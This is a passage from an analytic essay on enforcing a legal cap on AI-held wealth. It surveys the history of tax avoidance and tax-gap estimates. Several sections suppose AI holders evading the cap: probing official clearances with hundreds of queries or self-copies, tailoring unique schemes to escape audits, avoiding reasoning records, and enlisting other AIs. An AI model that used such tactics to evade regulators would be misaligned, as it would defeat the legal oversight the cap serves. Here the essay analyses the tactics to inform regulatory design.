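Putting the burden of proof on officials makes an honest holder less likely to lose a doubtful case. Calfee and Craswell note that burdens of proof affect the chance of liability. Suppose that, in the example, requiring clear proof moved the uncertain range from $8–12 million to $10–14 million. A holder facing the $400,000 penalty would then stop at $10 million, as the legislature intended. But planners benefit too. Cowx and Kerr found that GAARs reduced avoidance most where taxpayers bore the burden of proof. Officials could carry the burden more easily if AI holders had to keep the logs that Salib and Goldstein propose.

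### Using clearances to find the boundary

A clearance is a binding official answer on how the law treats a planned arrangement. It helps an honest holder more directly than the other remedies because it settles that holder's own case. Baker and Raskolnikov show that people who don't mind risk gain from greater legal uncertainty if they act only after a cautious regulator has cleared their plans. If the regulator would usually refuse, a wider spread of possible answers raises the chance of approval, and a refusal does the applicant little harm.

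A capable planner could take advantage of this by asking many questions. If the only unknown were a number between $8 million and $12 million, it could ask about $10 million, then $9 million or $11 million, and so on. Each answer would halve the range, and after twelve answers the planner would know the limit to within $1,000. The terms of a lease or a trust are harder to explore because they don't lie along a single scale. An arrangement with twenty features, each present or absent, has more than a million versions, but a planner that learned from each answer would not have to ask about most of them.

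Finding the boundary does no harm if officials have put it in the right place. A holder that learns which leases are acceptable and signs only those is doing what the legislature wants. The danger is that officials will approve abusive arrangements by mistake. If they wrongly approved 1 per cent of them, and their mistakes were independent, a planner that submitted 300 different abusive schemes would have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one approved, and one might be enough to hold all its excess wealth.

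Officials could charge a substantial fee, answer questions only about transactions the applicant is ready to carry out, and limit the number of applications each year. They would also have to treat copies of an AI as one applicant, because otherwise each copy could apply separately to get around the limit. The law could also let officials withdraw a mistaken clearance after, say, a year's notice. The holder would keep what it had gained by then, but would have to bring its wealth back under the cap. An honest holder would have a year to rearrange its affairs, which is less protection than a permanent clearance but far more than a GAAR gives on its own.

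### Whether better prediction removes the harm

An AI holder that could predict courts well would suffer less from a vague standard. Suppose it can narrow the range in the earlier example from $8–12 million to $9–11 million. With a $400,000 penalty, it would stop at $9 million instead of $8 million, losing less to excessive caution. With a $180,000 penalty, the less certain holder would keep all $12 million, because each extra $1 million adds only $45,000 to its expected penalty. The better predictor would stop at $9 million, because each extra $1 million in the narrower range would add $90,000. In these cases, better prediction moves the holder closer to the intended line, whether it would otherwise have kept too little or too much. This fits the argument of *Probabilistic Compliance*, a law review article, that less uncertainty tends to lead people to take more compliant positions.

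The same article argues that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. An AI that predicts courts well could find arrangements that courts would barely uphold, and sell what it learns to other holders. It might also predict less well than its general ability suggests, because it would have no past cases on a new cap to learn from. Even an excellent forecaster might have given PepsiCo little better than an even chance of winning.

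AI holders would also differ in skill. The holder with the most advanced model could predict where the boundary lies and work close to it at little risk. A translation AI with $9 million might stop expanding because it could not afford a comparable forecast, even though it would pose much less of the danger the cap is meant to prevent.

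## Who has won the contest between tax planners and tax authorities

Governments have used fixed limits, detailed codes and open standards to fight legal avoidance for more than seven centuries, and the results can be used to test all four views. One of the earliest English examples is among the closest to a cap on AI wealth, because it limited what owners that never die could hold.

### Land and the undying monastery

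In medieval England a tenant owed his lord services for his land. When a tenant died, the lord took a payment from the heir, kept the land's income while the heir was a child, and recovered the land if there was no heir. A monastery never died, so a lord whose tenant gave land to one lost these profits permanently. Lawyers called such ownership mortmain, or "dead hand", a term that the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Mortmain* traces to Old French.

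An early ban applied only to religious houses, so bishops escaped it. According to *Mortmain* in the 1797 Encyclopaedia Britannica, the houses got round it too, by buying land of which they were already lords or by taking leases of a thousand years or more. The judge Sir Edward Coke remarked that they always had the most learned lawyers they could get.

Edward I responded in 1279 with a statute that combined a rule with a standard. It forbade anyone to buy, sell or receive land under the appearance of a gift or lease, or to acquire it "by craft or wile", if that would bring it into mortmain (translation in the Internet History Sourcebooks Project's *Statute of Mortmain, 1279*). The penalty was forfeiture. The immediate lord had a year to seize the land, the next lord up had six months if the first did nothing, and the king could take it if every lord failed to act. Like Pillar Two's chain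 of tax collectors, this gave several parties a reason to enforce the law.

The monasteries then turned to the courts. When a donor wanted to give land to a monastery, the monastery would sue for it under an invented older title, and the donor would offer no defence. The Encyclopaedia Britannica explains that this worked because the ban covered only gifts and conveyances between the parties. The words "craft or wile" seem broad enough to cover a sham lawsuit, but they evidently did not stop the practice. A second statute, in 1285, required a jury to decide who really had the right to the land.

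The next device lasted much longer. A donor gave land to friends, who held it "to the use of" the monastery. The friends were the legal owners, and the monastery took the income. According to the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the courts of equity, which clergymen then ran, held that conscience bound the friends to hand over the profits, so the monastery had an enforceable claim without legal ownership. Without that duty, the friends could have kept the rents. The AI holder seems to face a similar risk with the associate who holds title to its computers. Parliament did not extend the ban to land held this way until 1391, 112 years after the original statute, and even then a royal licence could make the arrangement lawful.

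Avoidance was common but far from total. Thorney Abbey, in the Cambridgeshire fens, used dozens of evasions between 1279 and 1348, yet most of the land it acquired in those years came in other ways. Mortmain is therefore stronger evidence that precise limits allow some avoidance than that they allow unlimited avoidance. It also shows how much depends on the courts, so a legislature that capped AI wealth would have to stop judges from enforcing side agreements that gave an AI the benefit of property it did not own.

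### The Statute of Uses

Lay families also adopted the use. A landowner would give his land to several friends, who held it for him and then for whomever he named. Because he no longer owned the land when he died, his lord could not collect the usual payments from his heir. Henry VIII had more to lose from this than any other lord, and his Statute of Uses (1535) treated the person who benefited from the land as its legal owner, much as the redrafted AI cap would count anything an AI has a right to use.

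The statute restored much of the Crown's income, but it also took away the landowners' main way of leaving land by will. Their anger contributed to a northern rebellion in 1536, and in 1540 Parliament let them leave most of their land by will. Lawyers meanwhile found gaps in the statute, which did not cover leases or arrangements in which the friends had real duties to perform. Judges held in 1557 that a second use placed on top of the first had no effect, but in the next century the equity courts began to enforce such second uses, and the modern trust grew partly out of that change.

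By then the contest mattered less, because Parliament had abolished most of the feudal payments in 1660. A broad attribution rule had protected those payments for about a century. Defenders of rules could reasonably count that as a success, although the rule caused a political backlash and eventually failed.

### More detail and a six-day company

American tax law went through a faster version of this cycle. *Codifying Judicial Doctrines* (Bank 2001) describes how taxpayers exploited gaps in the fairly brief rules Congress wrote in 1921 to let companies reorganise without paying tax. In 1924 Congress replaced them with rules so detailed that an explanation of the proposed changes filled almost two pages of the *New York Times*. Lawyers found loopholes in those too. By 1933 a House subcommittee had listed eight abuses and wanted to abolish tax-free reorganisations altogether. The Treasury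 proposed general provisions, with regulations to deal with abuses as they arose, but in 1934 Congress chose even more detailed rules.

Evelyn Gregory had used the old rules in 1928. A company she owned held about $133,000 of shares in another business, Monitor. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she created a new company, had the old one transfer the Monitor shares to it, and received the new company's shares tax-free as part of a "reorganization". She dissolved the new company six days after creating it, took the Monitor shares, sold them, and reported a capital gain of about $76,000, which was taxed more lightly than a dividend.

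Each step of Gregory's transaction matched the statute, but in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against her. The new company had no business and existed only to carry the shares to her, which was not what Congress had meant by a reorganisation. Congress had already closed the gap for later taxpayers in 1934 by removing the provision she relied on, but her own case was decided by a judicial standard.

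### British judges change their approach

Four months after *Gregory*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took almost the opposite view (the case is usually dated 1936, from its place in the law reports). The Duke of Westminster had signed deeds promising annual payments to his gardener and other servants. He could deduct these payments from his income for surtax, but not domestic wages. A letter told the gardener that the Duke expected him to count the payments towards his usual pay. The judges ruled for the Duke by four to one, refusing to treat the payments as wages merely because they had the same effect. Parliament narrowed the relief in stages and abolished it for most new deeds between individuals in 1988.

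The Duke's victory encouraged schemes with no commercial content. Ramsay, a farming company with a large taxable gain, bought one in 1973. It bought shares in a company and made that company two loans of about £219,000 each, both at 11 per cent interest. It then used a right to double the interest rate on one loan and cut the rate on the other to zero. The first loan became more valuable, and Ramsay sold it for a gain of about £173,000, which it claimed was exempt. The shares lost about £176,000, which it claimed as a deductible loss. In 1981 the House of Lords looked at the scheme as a whole and found that Ramsay had suffered no real loss.

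*Furniss v Dawson* (1984) went further, because the transaction had a genuine result. The Dawson family wanted to sell their clothing companies to a buyer for about £152,000. In 1971 they exchanged their shares for shares in a new Isle of Man company, which sold the businesses to the buyer the same day. The family meant to postpone their tax until they sold the new shares. The judges ignored the exchange because the family had planned both steps in advance and the exchange had no purpose except to avoid tax.

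Taxpayers could still win. In *Barclays Mercantile v Mawson* (2004), a Barclays company had bought a gas pipeline from the Irish state gas company in 1993 for about £91 million, leased it back, and claimed tax allowances for the cost. Most of the money returned to the Barclays group as a deposit. The House of Lords allowed the claim because Barclays had spent money on equipment for its leasing business, which was all the rule required, regardless of what the seller did with the money.

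American companies tried a similar method with city buses, sewers and bridges. *Corporate Shams* (Blank and Staudt 2012) cites an official estimate that the companies claimed more than $35 billion of deductions this way, while the cities kept control of the assets. American courts mostly refused the deductions. The two countries' judges reached different results partly because they found different purposes in their statutes, so a broad power to look past a transaction's legal form does not make outcomes uniform.

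### The American shelter boom

An earlier rule against tax shelters had worked. In the 1970s and early 1980s many doctors and dentists bought shares in partnerships that produced paper losses, which they set against their salaries. In 1986 Congress generally allowed them to set losses from a "passive" business only against passive income, and the market for these shelters largely collapsed. Under the Treasury's regulations, someone who works in the business for more than 500 hours a year is exempt. This favours the defenders of rules, because a dentist has to work those hours and cannot replace them with a contract.

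Planners moved on to companies and people with large capital gains. Joseph Bankman, a Stanford law professor, is often credited with estimating that corporate shelters cost about $10 billion a year by the late 1990s. *Textualism and Tax Shelters* (Cunningham and Repetti, 2004) attributes a $10 billion figure for 1999 to Martin Sullivan. Earlier in the month he gave that figure, Sullivan had told Congress that the shortfall was between $12 billion and $24 billion. The range is wide because most shelters were hidden.

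Son of BOSS was one of the most popular. (BOSS was an earlier shelter, the "Bond and Option Sales Strategy".) Suppose a client has made $20 million by selling a business and owes tax at 20 per cent, or $4 million:

1. She buys an option for $20 million and sells an almost identical one for $19.8 million, so her net outlay is only $200,000.
2. She transfers both options to a partnership. The tax cost of her stake rises by the value of property she puts in and falls by the liabilities the partnership takes over.
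3. She counts the $20 million option as property. She does not count the $19.8 million obligation as a liability, because she may never have to pay it.
4. She leaves the partnership, gets back $200,000, and claims a loss of $19.8 million.

Her taxable gain falls to $200,000 and her tax to $40,000. Even after an assumed $1 million in fees, she saves almost $3 million.

The scheme depended on the word "liability", but it sold because a lawyer's favourable opinion protected investors from various penalties. Cunningham and Repetti explain that such opinions had become easier to write as some judges turned to textualism, which relies on a statute's words and rejects evidence of what legislators meant. Some promoters believed that courts were most likely to respect a scheme based on detailed and complex law, and many of them therefore used partnerships. Neither the Treasury's 1994 partnership standard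 nor *Gregory* stopped them.

A standard doesn't deter tax schemes that officials never see. Most shelters used partnerships or similar entities, and the tax authority audited only 0.39 per cent of such entities' returns in 2002. Even if every audit had uncovered the scheme and led to a 40 per cent penalty, a client saving $4 million would have faced an expected cost of about $22,000 in repaid tax and penalties.

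In August 2000 the tax authority made Son of BOSS a "listed transaction", which meant that anyone who used it or something substantially similar had to disclose it. Congress changed the rule on such obligations in December 2000. The tax authority also went to court to obtain client lists from promoters, and in 2004 it offered a settlement that reduced the penalty for clients who gave up the claimed losses. By March 2005 it had collected $3.2 billion from 1,165 taxpayers, an average of about $2.7 million each.

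Some clients kept their tax savings because officials acted too late. Officials normally have three years to reassess a return, or six if the taxpayer left out a large part of their income. In *United States v. Home Concrete & Supply* (2012), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that overstating the cost of an asset did not count as leaving out income, so the three-year limit applied and the taxpayers won without having to show that the shelter worked. Congress changed that rule in 2015.

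The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found out why advisers had taken the risk when it investigated the accounting firm KPMG. The inquiry, which held hearings in November 2003, examined four shelters that had earned the firm at least $124 million in fees. A KPMG partner had argued in an internal memo against registering one of them with the government. He calculated that the average sale brought in $360,000 and that the maximum penalty for not registering was $31,000.

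Congress raised these penalties in 2004. An adviser who failed to report a listed transaction now risked a penalty of $200,000 or half the fee, whichever was greater, with the half rising to three-quarters if the failure was deliberate. On a $360,000 fee, the penalty for deliberately failing to report rose from $31,000 to $270,000. KPMG admitted wrongdoing in 2005 and agreed to pay $456 million. The law firm Jenkens & Gilchrist closed in 2007 after agreeing to a $76 million penalty, and Deutsche Bank, which had financed several shelters, paid about $554 million in 2010. Punishing individuals was harder, and a judge dismissed charges against 13 former KPMG employees because prosecutors had pressed the firm to stop paying their legal fees.

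### Disclosure in Britain

Britain put disclosure first. From 2004, promoters had to describe certain schemes to the tax authority within days of offering them, and their clients had to put the scheme's reference number on their tax returns. Officials could therefore ask Parliament to close a loophole before many people had used it.

Disclosure did not stop promoters from creating new schemes. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reported in 2012 that promoters had disclosed more than 2,300 schemes and were still producing over 100 new ones a year. Tax officials had a backlog of about 41,000 cases involving marketed schemes, and users kept the disputed money while they waited. In 2014 Parliament let officials demand the disputed tax before a court had ruled, with a refund if the taxpayer won. Users then lost the benefit of delay, and demand from wealthy clients fell.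 Several of the remaining promoters moved offshore and sold cruder schemes to contractors and agency workers, often without disclosing them.

### Liberty Global

The most recent large American dispute involves the telecommunications company Liberty Global (LGI) and began soon after Congress rewrote US international tax rules in December 2017. TaxProf Blog's *Liberty Global and the Economic Substance Problem* (2026) describes LGI's plan, code-named Project Soy, to move its stake in Telenet, a Belgian cable business, to its British parent without paying US tax on the gain. The new law lets US companies deduct certain dividends from foreign subsidiaries in full. When a company sells a foreign subsidiary, the law treats the gain as a dividend, up to the amount of the subsidiary's accumulated earnings.

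Telenet's holding company did not have enough such earnings, so the first three steps turned a Belgian subsidiary that US tax law had ignored into one that it treated as a corporation. These steps generated about $4.8 billion in earnings, according to Alston & Bird (2026). Another part of the new law would normally have taxed a US shareholder on this income, but only if the shareholder still owned the company on the last day of the tax year. LGI's group completed the sale on 28 December 2018, three days before the year ended. The invented AI cap is open to the same kind of planning because it applies only on 31 December.

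The Treasury responded in 2019 with retroactive regulations covering the transaction. In 2022 a trial court struck down the temporary version because the Treasury had skipped the required public consultation. The government then relied on the economic substance doctrine and won the case, in which LGI had sued for a refund of about $110 million. On 21 April 2026 a federal appeal court upheld that result by two to one, which denied LGI a $2.4 billion deduction, according to the National Law Review's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion* (2026). Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit rejects invitation for full-court review of tax-avoidance case* (2026) reports that the full court voted nine to three on 17 August against rehearing the case.

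The majority held that the economic substance doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the tax code mechanically to get a benefit Congress did not intend. Judge Eid agreed that Congress had not intended LGI's deduction, but argued that the doctrine should apply only if the statute refers to economic reality or the taxpayer's motive. Fenwick's *Tenth Circuit Upholds Controversial Application of the Economic Substance Doctrine* notes that she also pointed out that Telenet's gain was genuine. When the Tenth Circuit refused a rehearing in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), she wrote in dissent that the majority's test left too much to courts and the government.

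Commentators disagree about who was right. TaxProf Blog says that looking for Congress's intent in such a large bill is often futile, and that moving Telenet was a real transaction which LGI merely carried out tax-efficiently. Jack Townsend calls the steps farcical and thinks the majority was correct (*Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit*, Federal Tax Procedure Blog, 2026). LGI conceded that its first three steps lacked economic substance, so it is a poor example of an innocent taxpayer harmed by a vague standard. But the majority's wording applies well beyond LGI, and a company with a better reason for its steps could fairly worry about it.

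### Patel and the question of relevance

In *Patel v. Commissioner* (November 2025), the US Tax Court had unanimously taken a narrower approach. The taxpayers had deducted payments to insurance companies they controlled, and the court had ruled in 2024 that the arrangement was not insurance. It now had to decide whether the economic substance penalty applied. Miller & Chevalier's *Tax Court Decision in Patel Clarifies Scope of the Economic Substance Doctrine* explains that the court first decided, as a separate question, whether the doctrine was relevant, by looking at how judges had used it before Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. The court found a similar insurance case from 1995, concluded that the doctrine was relevant, and ruled against the taxpayers because their money had travelled in a circle.

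The taxpayers faced the 40 per cent penalty because they had not adequately disclosed the arrangement. To get the lower rate, a taxpayer must disclose when filing the return rather than wait for officials to ask questions, according to Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025). The court followed *Patel* in May 2026 when it penalised the owner of a metal coating business over a similar insurance arrangement, as Bloomberg Law's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026) reports.

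Mondaq's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* reports that a trade association supporting LGI counted four different tests of relevance in the two disputes. Mondaq's *Court Wins Give IRS Stronger Hand On Economic Substance* suggests that the difference may matter less than it seems, since the government won both. But the Tax Court generally follows the appeals court that would hear the taxpayer's appeal, so the same scheme could face different tests depending on the state where the taxpayer lives. A capable planner would notice this, and an AI holder could probably move its business more easily than a cable company.

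The *Patel* method also has a weakness against a planner that invents new schemes. The law firm Miller & Chevalier observes that past cases give little guidance when a transaction resembles none of them, and suggests that the lack of a comparable case may itself show that the doctrine is irrelevant. If so, more original schemes would be safer.

### Patterns in the Supreme Court

Many scholars think court decisions about avoidance are erratic, which is also the critics' main complaint against standards. Blank and Staudt tested this by reviewing every US Supreme Court tax case since 1909, nearly a thousand, and modelling the outcomes of those in which the government accused a company of abuse. The pattern was clearer than they had expected, with the Court more likely to find abuse if the transaction was highly complex, if the company had treated it inconsistently in its tax return and its accounts,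 or if the company had asked for a large refund. Whether the transaction had a business purpose mattered less than the academic debate suggests.

The study gives some support to standards, because an honest holder has less to worry about if courts are fairly consistent. But Blank and Staudt also point out that companies' lawyers can exploit the results. An AI planner could avoid the warning signs by keeping its accounts consistent, claiming its savings on the original return instead of asking for a refund, and preferring schemes with few steps. Project Soy showed at least two of these signs, since it had four steps and ended in a refund claim. The study's sample is also unusual, because the Supreme Court chooses most of its tax cases and hears very few, so the study cannot show how often ordinary disputes end predictably.

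### What decided the outcomes

Seven of the court cases show how long planners could wait for a final answer:

| Case | Arrangement made | Final ruling | Approximate delay | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gregory* | 1928 | 1935 | 6 years | Government |
| *Duke of Westminster* | 1930 | 1935 | 5 years | Taxpayer |
| *Ramsay* | 1973 | 1981 | 8 years | Government |
| *Furniss* | 1971 | 1984 | 12 years | Government |
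| *Mawson* | 1993 | 2004 | 11 years | Taxpayer |
| *Home Concrete* | 1999 | 2012 | 13 years | Taxpayer |
| *Liberty Global* | 2018 | 2026 | 8 years | Government |

These are famous cases, not a representative sample, but other disputes have taken as long. Law360's *Tax Court Nixes Trader's $170M Dividend Tax Break* reports that a trading firm lost a case over deductions it had claimed for 2012. The median delay in the table is eight years. An AI holder that kept $4 million outside its cap for that long, earning 10 per cent a year, would have about $8.6 million there when the court ruled.

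The form of the law clearly affected some results. Standards let governments cancel schemes such as Gregory's and LGI's after the fact, which a new rule for future transactions could not do. But the 1924 code and the 1986 restriction on passive losses both consisted of detailed rules, and the code encouraged avoidance while the restriction mostly prevented it. The restriction made the tax result depend on work that an investor would have had to do.

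But the shelter boom happened under a standard the Supreme Court had established more than sixty years earlier. The chance of getting caught was the main thing that changed in the early 2000s. Listing and client lists helped officials identify whom to pursue, and heavier penalties gave advisers a reason to report. Britain's backlog shows that disclosure also needs enough officials to act on it, or a way to make the taxpayer bear the cost of waiting. The history therefore favours combining rules and standards, though whether either deters anybody depends on disclosure and enforcement.

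### Enforcement without human advisers

Much of this success depended on shelters needing human sellers. An accounting firm could lose its business, a lawyer could lose his licence, and both kept client lists that the authorities could seize. An AI holder that did its own planning would have neither a licence nor a client list. It would also not need an outside lawyer's opinion, though a legislature could address that by ensuring that opinion letters don't protect against penalties, as Congress did when it made the economic substance penalty a strict liability one.

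Mass marketing also made shelters easier to find. Suppose officials audit 1 per cent of holders at random. If 1,000 holders use the same scheme, officials are almost certain to find at least one and can then list the scheme for everyone. If an AI designs a different scheme for each holder, each scheme has a 99 per cent chance of escaping notice. Britain's disclosure rules would have a similar difficulty, because several of their tests rely on signs of a market, such as a premium fee or a promoter who wants to keep the scheme secret from competitors. Britain does require some users to report schemes they design themselves, and a cap would have to extend that duty to every large AI holder.

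The Senate inquiry relied heavily on KPMG's internal emails, in which people argued about what they were doing. An AI planner might leave no comparable evidence unless the law required it to record its reasoning and officials could trust that record.

Penalties on other participants would still work. Son of BOSS needed banks to supply the options, and an AI that keeps property out of its own name needs someone else to hold it. A human associate who risked a fine or prison would be harder to recruit, although another AI with the same goals might not be deterred by either.

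Britain's early-payment rule depends least on who designed the scheme. Under a similar rule for a wealth cap, officials could make an AI place disputed property with a bank until a court ruled, so a clever arrangement would gain it nothing in the meantime. The same power could badly hurt an honest AI. If officials wrongly made it hand over its computers and the case took eight years, they would be obsolete by the time it got them back.

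## What tax gaps show about how much leaks

Court cases and shelter booms show how planners defeat particular rules, but they are a poor guide to how much tax a country loses overall. Many governments estimate that loss as a tax gap, the difference between the tax an authority thinks is due and the tax people pay. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, has published an estimate every year since 2009. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026) puts the gap at £59.2 billion for the 2024–25 tax year, which is 6.4 per cent of the £924.4 billion due. A legislature might accept a cap on AI wealth that leaked at that rate, but the estimate leaves out most of the planning that succeeds.

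### What HMRC counts as missing

HMRC treats tax as due if people would have paid it by following both the letter of the law and HMRC's view of what Parliament intended. A scheme that complies with the wording of a statute therefore still adds to the tax gap if HMRC thinks Parliament never meant to allow it. HMRC explained in Taxation (2012), a magazine for tax advisers, that it counts such schemes mainly for practical reasons: they reduce revenue, and HMRC has to challenge them or advise ministers to change the law.

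HMRC's tax gap excludes planning that HMRC accepts as lawful. Suppose three companies each cut their tax by £1 million. The first claims a relief as Parliament intended, the second books profits in a foreign subsidiary under an arrangement that HMRC accepts, and the third buys a circular scheme that HMRC rejects. Only the third company's £1 million is in the gap. Critics want the second company's included too. Tax Research UK's *The UK tax gap is 90 billion a year* (2019) criticises HMRC for leaving out profit shifting by companies such as Google and people who form companies to save national insurance. Lacey (2026), in *Tax gap 2026*, written for the campaign group Tax Justice UK, makes the same point about profits that companies legally book overseas.

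Others think HMRC includes too much in the tax gap. Tax Journal (2014) objected that HMRC uses the spirit of the law only to increase the tax due, and still expects payment when the letter of the law taxes something that its spirit would not. The gap also includes "legal interpretation", the tax at stake where HMRC and a taxpayer disagree about the law, and in some of those cases the taxpayer will be right.

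These choices can matter more than any measurement. For 2009–10, HMRC estimated a gap of £35 billion, including £5 billion of avoidance. Tax Research UK estimated £120 billion, including £25 billion of avoidance. In a reply reproduced in Tax Research UK's *HMRC comment on my tax gap estimates via the Treasury Select Committee* (2012), HMRC called the larger total very misleading and said it confused the gap with legitimate reliefs and the timing of payments.

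The estimation method also affects which losses the tax gap includes. For VAT and excise duties, HMRC mostly works from the top down, using independent data on what people buy to calculate the tax due and then subtracting what it received. If people buy £1 billion of goods taxed at 20 per cent and HMRC receives £185 million, the gap is £15 million, whatever the cause. For most income tax and corporation tax, it works from the bottom up. Its staff check a random sample of returns, or investigate suspicious ones, and statisticians scale up what they find. HMRC then defines the total tax due as the gap plus the tax received, so tax lost to a scheme that nobody finds is missing from both the gap and the total.

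*TaxGap briefing* (2019), from the British think tank TaxWatch, notes that top-down estimates should in theory be better at catching undisclosed avoidance. But VAT, which is estimated this way, makes up only 20 per cent of the gap, while corporation tax and the taxes on personal income and gains make up 70 per cent. A wealth cap would resemble the second group, because private fortunes have no independent check like the one shops' sales provide for VAT.

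### One per cent of the gap

HMRC revises its estimates every year, and the recent revisions have been large. HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) gives these successive figures:

| Tax year | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 4.8% | 5.7% | 6.6% |
| 2023–24 | – | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| 2024–25 | – | – | 6.4% |

HMRC raised its cash estimate of the 2023–24 tax gap from £46.8 billion to £52.8 billion. It advises readers to look at the trend instead of the level, but the trend has changed too. TaxWatch's *The tax gap seems to be getting worse* (2026) points out that the previous edition showed the gap generally declining after about 2019–20, while the new one shows it rising overall since 2017–18. It adds that revisions almost always raise past figures.

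HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) estimated the tax lost to avoidance at £0.7 billion for 2023–24, about 1 per cent of the tax gap, or 8p for every £100 of tax due. Corporation tax accounted for £0.3 billion of this. Legal interpretation accounted for 12 per cent of the gap, or about £5.6 billion. That category probably includes much of what good planners do, because a company with a respectable argument is disputing the law and won't regard itself as avoiding tax. Avoidance and legal interpretation together come to only about 0.7 per cent of tax due.

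Carelessness makes up 35 per cent of the gap in the 2026 edition, and error makes up 16 per cent. *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* (2026), from the British accountants' institute ICAEW, puts evasion, criminal attacks and the hidden economy together at 26 per cent. Avoidance, legal interpretation and non-payment make up the remaining share of about 23 per cent, or £13.6 billion. These three made up 25 per cent in the previous edition, so a sharp rise in avoidance seems unlikely.

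The 1 per cent figure may not be reliable. HMRC uses assumptions and expert judgement, as well as its records, to divide the tax gap by behaviour, and the figure is low partly because a change of method in 2025 reduced avoidance's share. HMRC also gives its estimate for large partnerships an uncertainty rating of "very high", and partnerships were the favourite vehicle for American tax shelters.

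European figures have similar limits. According to ECO's *Europa perde 200 mil milhões por ano em receitas devido a lacunas* (2026), the European Commission estimates that EU countries lose more than €200 billion a year to non-compliance, a figure one of its officials called an underestimate. Governments also give up about €750 billion through exemptions, reduced rates and other reliefs. Realtid's *EU tappar över 200 miljarder euro i skatt* (2026) notes that the €200 billion total combines figures from different years. The gap excludes the €750 billion because legislators chose to forgo it. If a legislature exempted A-corps from a wealth cap, any official estimate of leakage would likewise exclude the money in them.

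### Why the best-advised companies have a small gap

TaxWatch reports that small businesses in Britain fail to pay 45 per cent of the corporation tax they owe, against 4.3 per cent for large businesses. This suggests that skilled advice is not the main cause of lost tax, since if it were, large businesses should have the larger gap. Lacey attributes about 45 per cent of the whole small-business gap to carelessness, confusion or error, which a superhuman planner would presumably avoid.

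One explanation is scrutiny. HMRC (2026) assigns an official to each of about 2,000 of the largest businesses and is investigating around half of the largest at any time. This work brought in £15.8 billion in 2024–25. Large businesses still accounted for about £7 billion of the tax gap, so without the investigations their share might have been three times as big. HMRC also credits £8.2 billion of revenue in 2025–26 to winning cases that discouraged other taxpayers from trying similar arrangements, though it has to estimate what those taxpayers would otherwise have done.

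The other explanation is that large companies can afford advisers who find arrangements HMRC will accept. Both explanations would produce a small measured gap, but they have opposite implications for a cap. Intensive scrutiny could restrain AI holders too, while arrangements that the authorities accept would let them keep wealth above the cap.

Wealth held abroad is also hard to trace. Eastern Eye's *More than £1 trillion sits in UK taxpayers' offshore accounts* reports TaxWatch's finding that UK taxpayers held £1.03 trillion in tax-haven accounts at the end of 2024. These accounts are legal, and their owners may have declared much of the income. But about a fifth of the offshore accounts reported to HMRC lacked a taxpayer identifier, and HMRC recovered only about £125 million a year, compared with the annual loss of £200 million to £700 million it estimated in 2018. HMRC hopes to publish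 a separate estimate of the offshore tax gap in 2027.

### Misreporting when someone else reports the income

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) projected a gross tax gap of $696 billion for 2022, about 15 per cent of tax due. Of this, $539 billion came from tax understated on returns, $94 billion from tax that people declared but did not pay on time, and $63 billion from people who filed no return. The IRS expected late payments and enforcement to eventually recover about $90 billion, leaving a net gap of $606 billion, or 13 per cent. The net figure is the better comparison with Britain's 6.4 per cent, because HMRC also subtracts what its investigations recover.

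The IRS estimates are more useful for what they reveal about different kinds of income:

| Who reports the income | Example | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| An employer, which also withholds tax | Wages | 1% |
| A third party, with no withholding | Interest and dividends | 6% |
| A third party, in part | Capital gains | 15% |
| Almost nobody but the taxpayer | A sole trader's profits | 55% |

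*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a Danish experiment in which the tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of more than 40,000 taxpayers. Evasion was close to zero on income that third parties reported and substantial on income that people reported themselves. This suggests that employees evade less than sole traders mainly because third parties report their income, though the two groups may also differ in honesty.

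This is good evidence for requiring banks and data centres to report an AI's holdings. But it mostly concerns false statements, and such reports do much less against an AI that has legally moved its money into a company it does not own.

### Profits that multinationals move

Economists have tried to measure what the official gaps leave out for multinational companies. In *The Missing Profits of Nations*, Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman compared the profits of foreign-owned and local companies with the wages each group paid. Foreign-owned companies looked far more profitable than local ones in tax havens, but no more profitable in most other countries. In Ireland, foreign-owned companies reported around $8 of profit for every $1 of wages.

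Suppose local companies in a haven make 50 cents of profit for every dollar of wages, while foreign-owned companies there pay $1 billion in wages and report $8 billion in profits. At the local rate, their profits would be $500 million, so most of the other $7.5 billion was probably earned elsewhere. By this kind of reasoning, the study estimated that multinationals shifted 36 per cent of their foreign profits to havens in 2015, or more than $600 billion. Wier and Zucman's later *Global Profit Shifting, 1975–2019* put the share at 37 per cent for 2019 and the resulting loss at about 10 per cent of the world's corporate tax revenue.

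A loss of 10 per cent in Britain would be about £9 billion a year, roughly thirty times HMRC's figure for corporation tax avoidance. The comparison is crude because it applies a world average to one country and mixes different years, but those flaws are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

The method's main weakness is that it infers profit shifting from unusual profits. A drug company's factory in Ireland may be very profitable with few workers because its machines and patents are valuable. *Double Counting Accounting*, by Blouin and Robinson, also found that American data on foreign subsidiaries can count the same profit twice when one subsidiary owns another. Correcting this reduced an earlier estimate of lost US revenue severalfold. The true figure is therefore uncertain, but even the low estimates imply that large companies save a lot of tax in ways that tax authorities mostly accept.

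### Billionaires and random audits

*How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (2025), by Balkir, Saez and colleagues, matched the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans to their tax returns. All the taxes these 400 paid came to an average of 24 per cent of their economic income in 2018–2020, compared with 30 per cent for the whole population and 45 per cent for people with the highest earnings from work. The taxes included their share of tax on companies they owned, and the income included profits those companies had kept.

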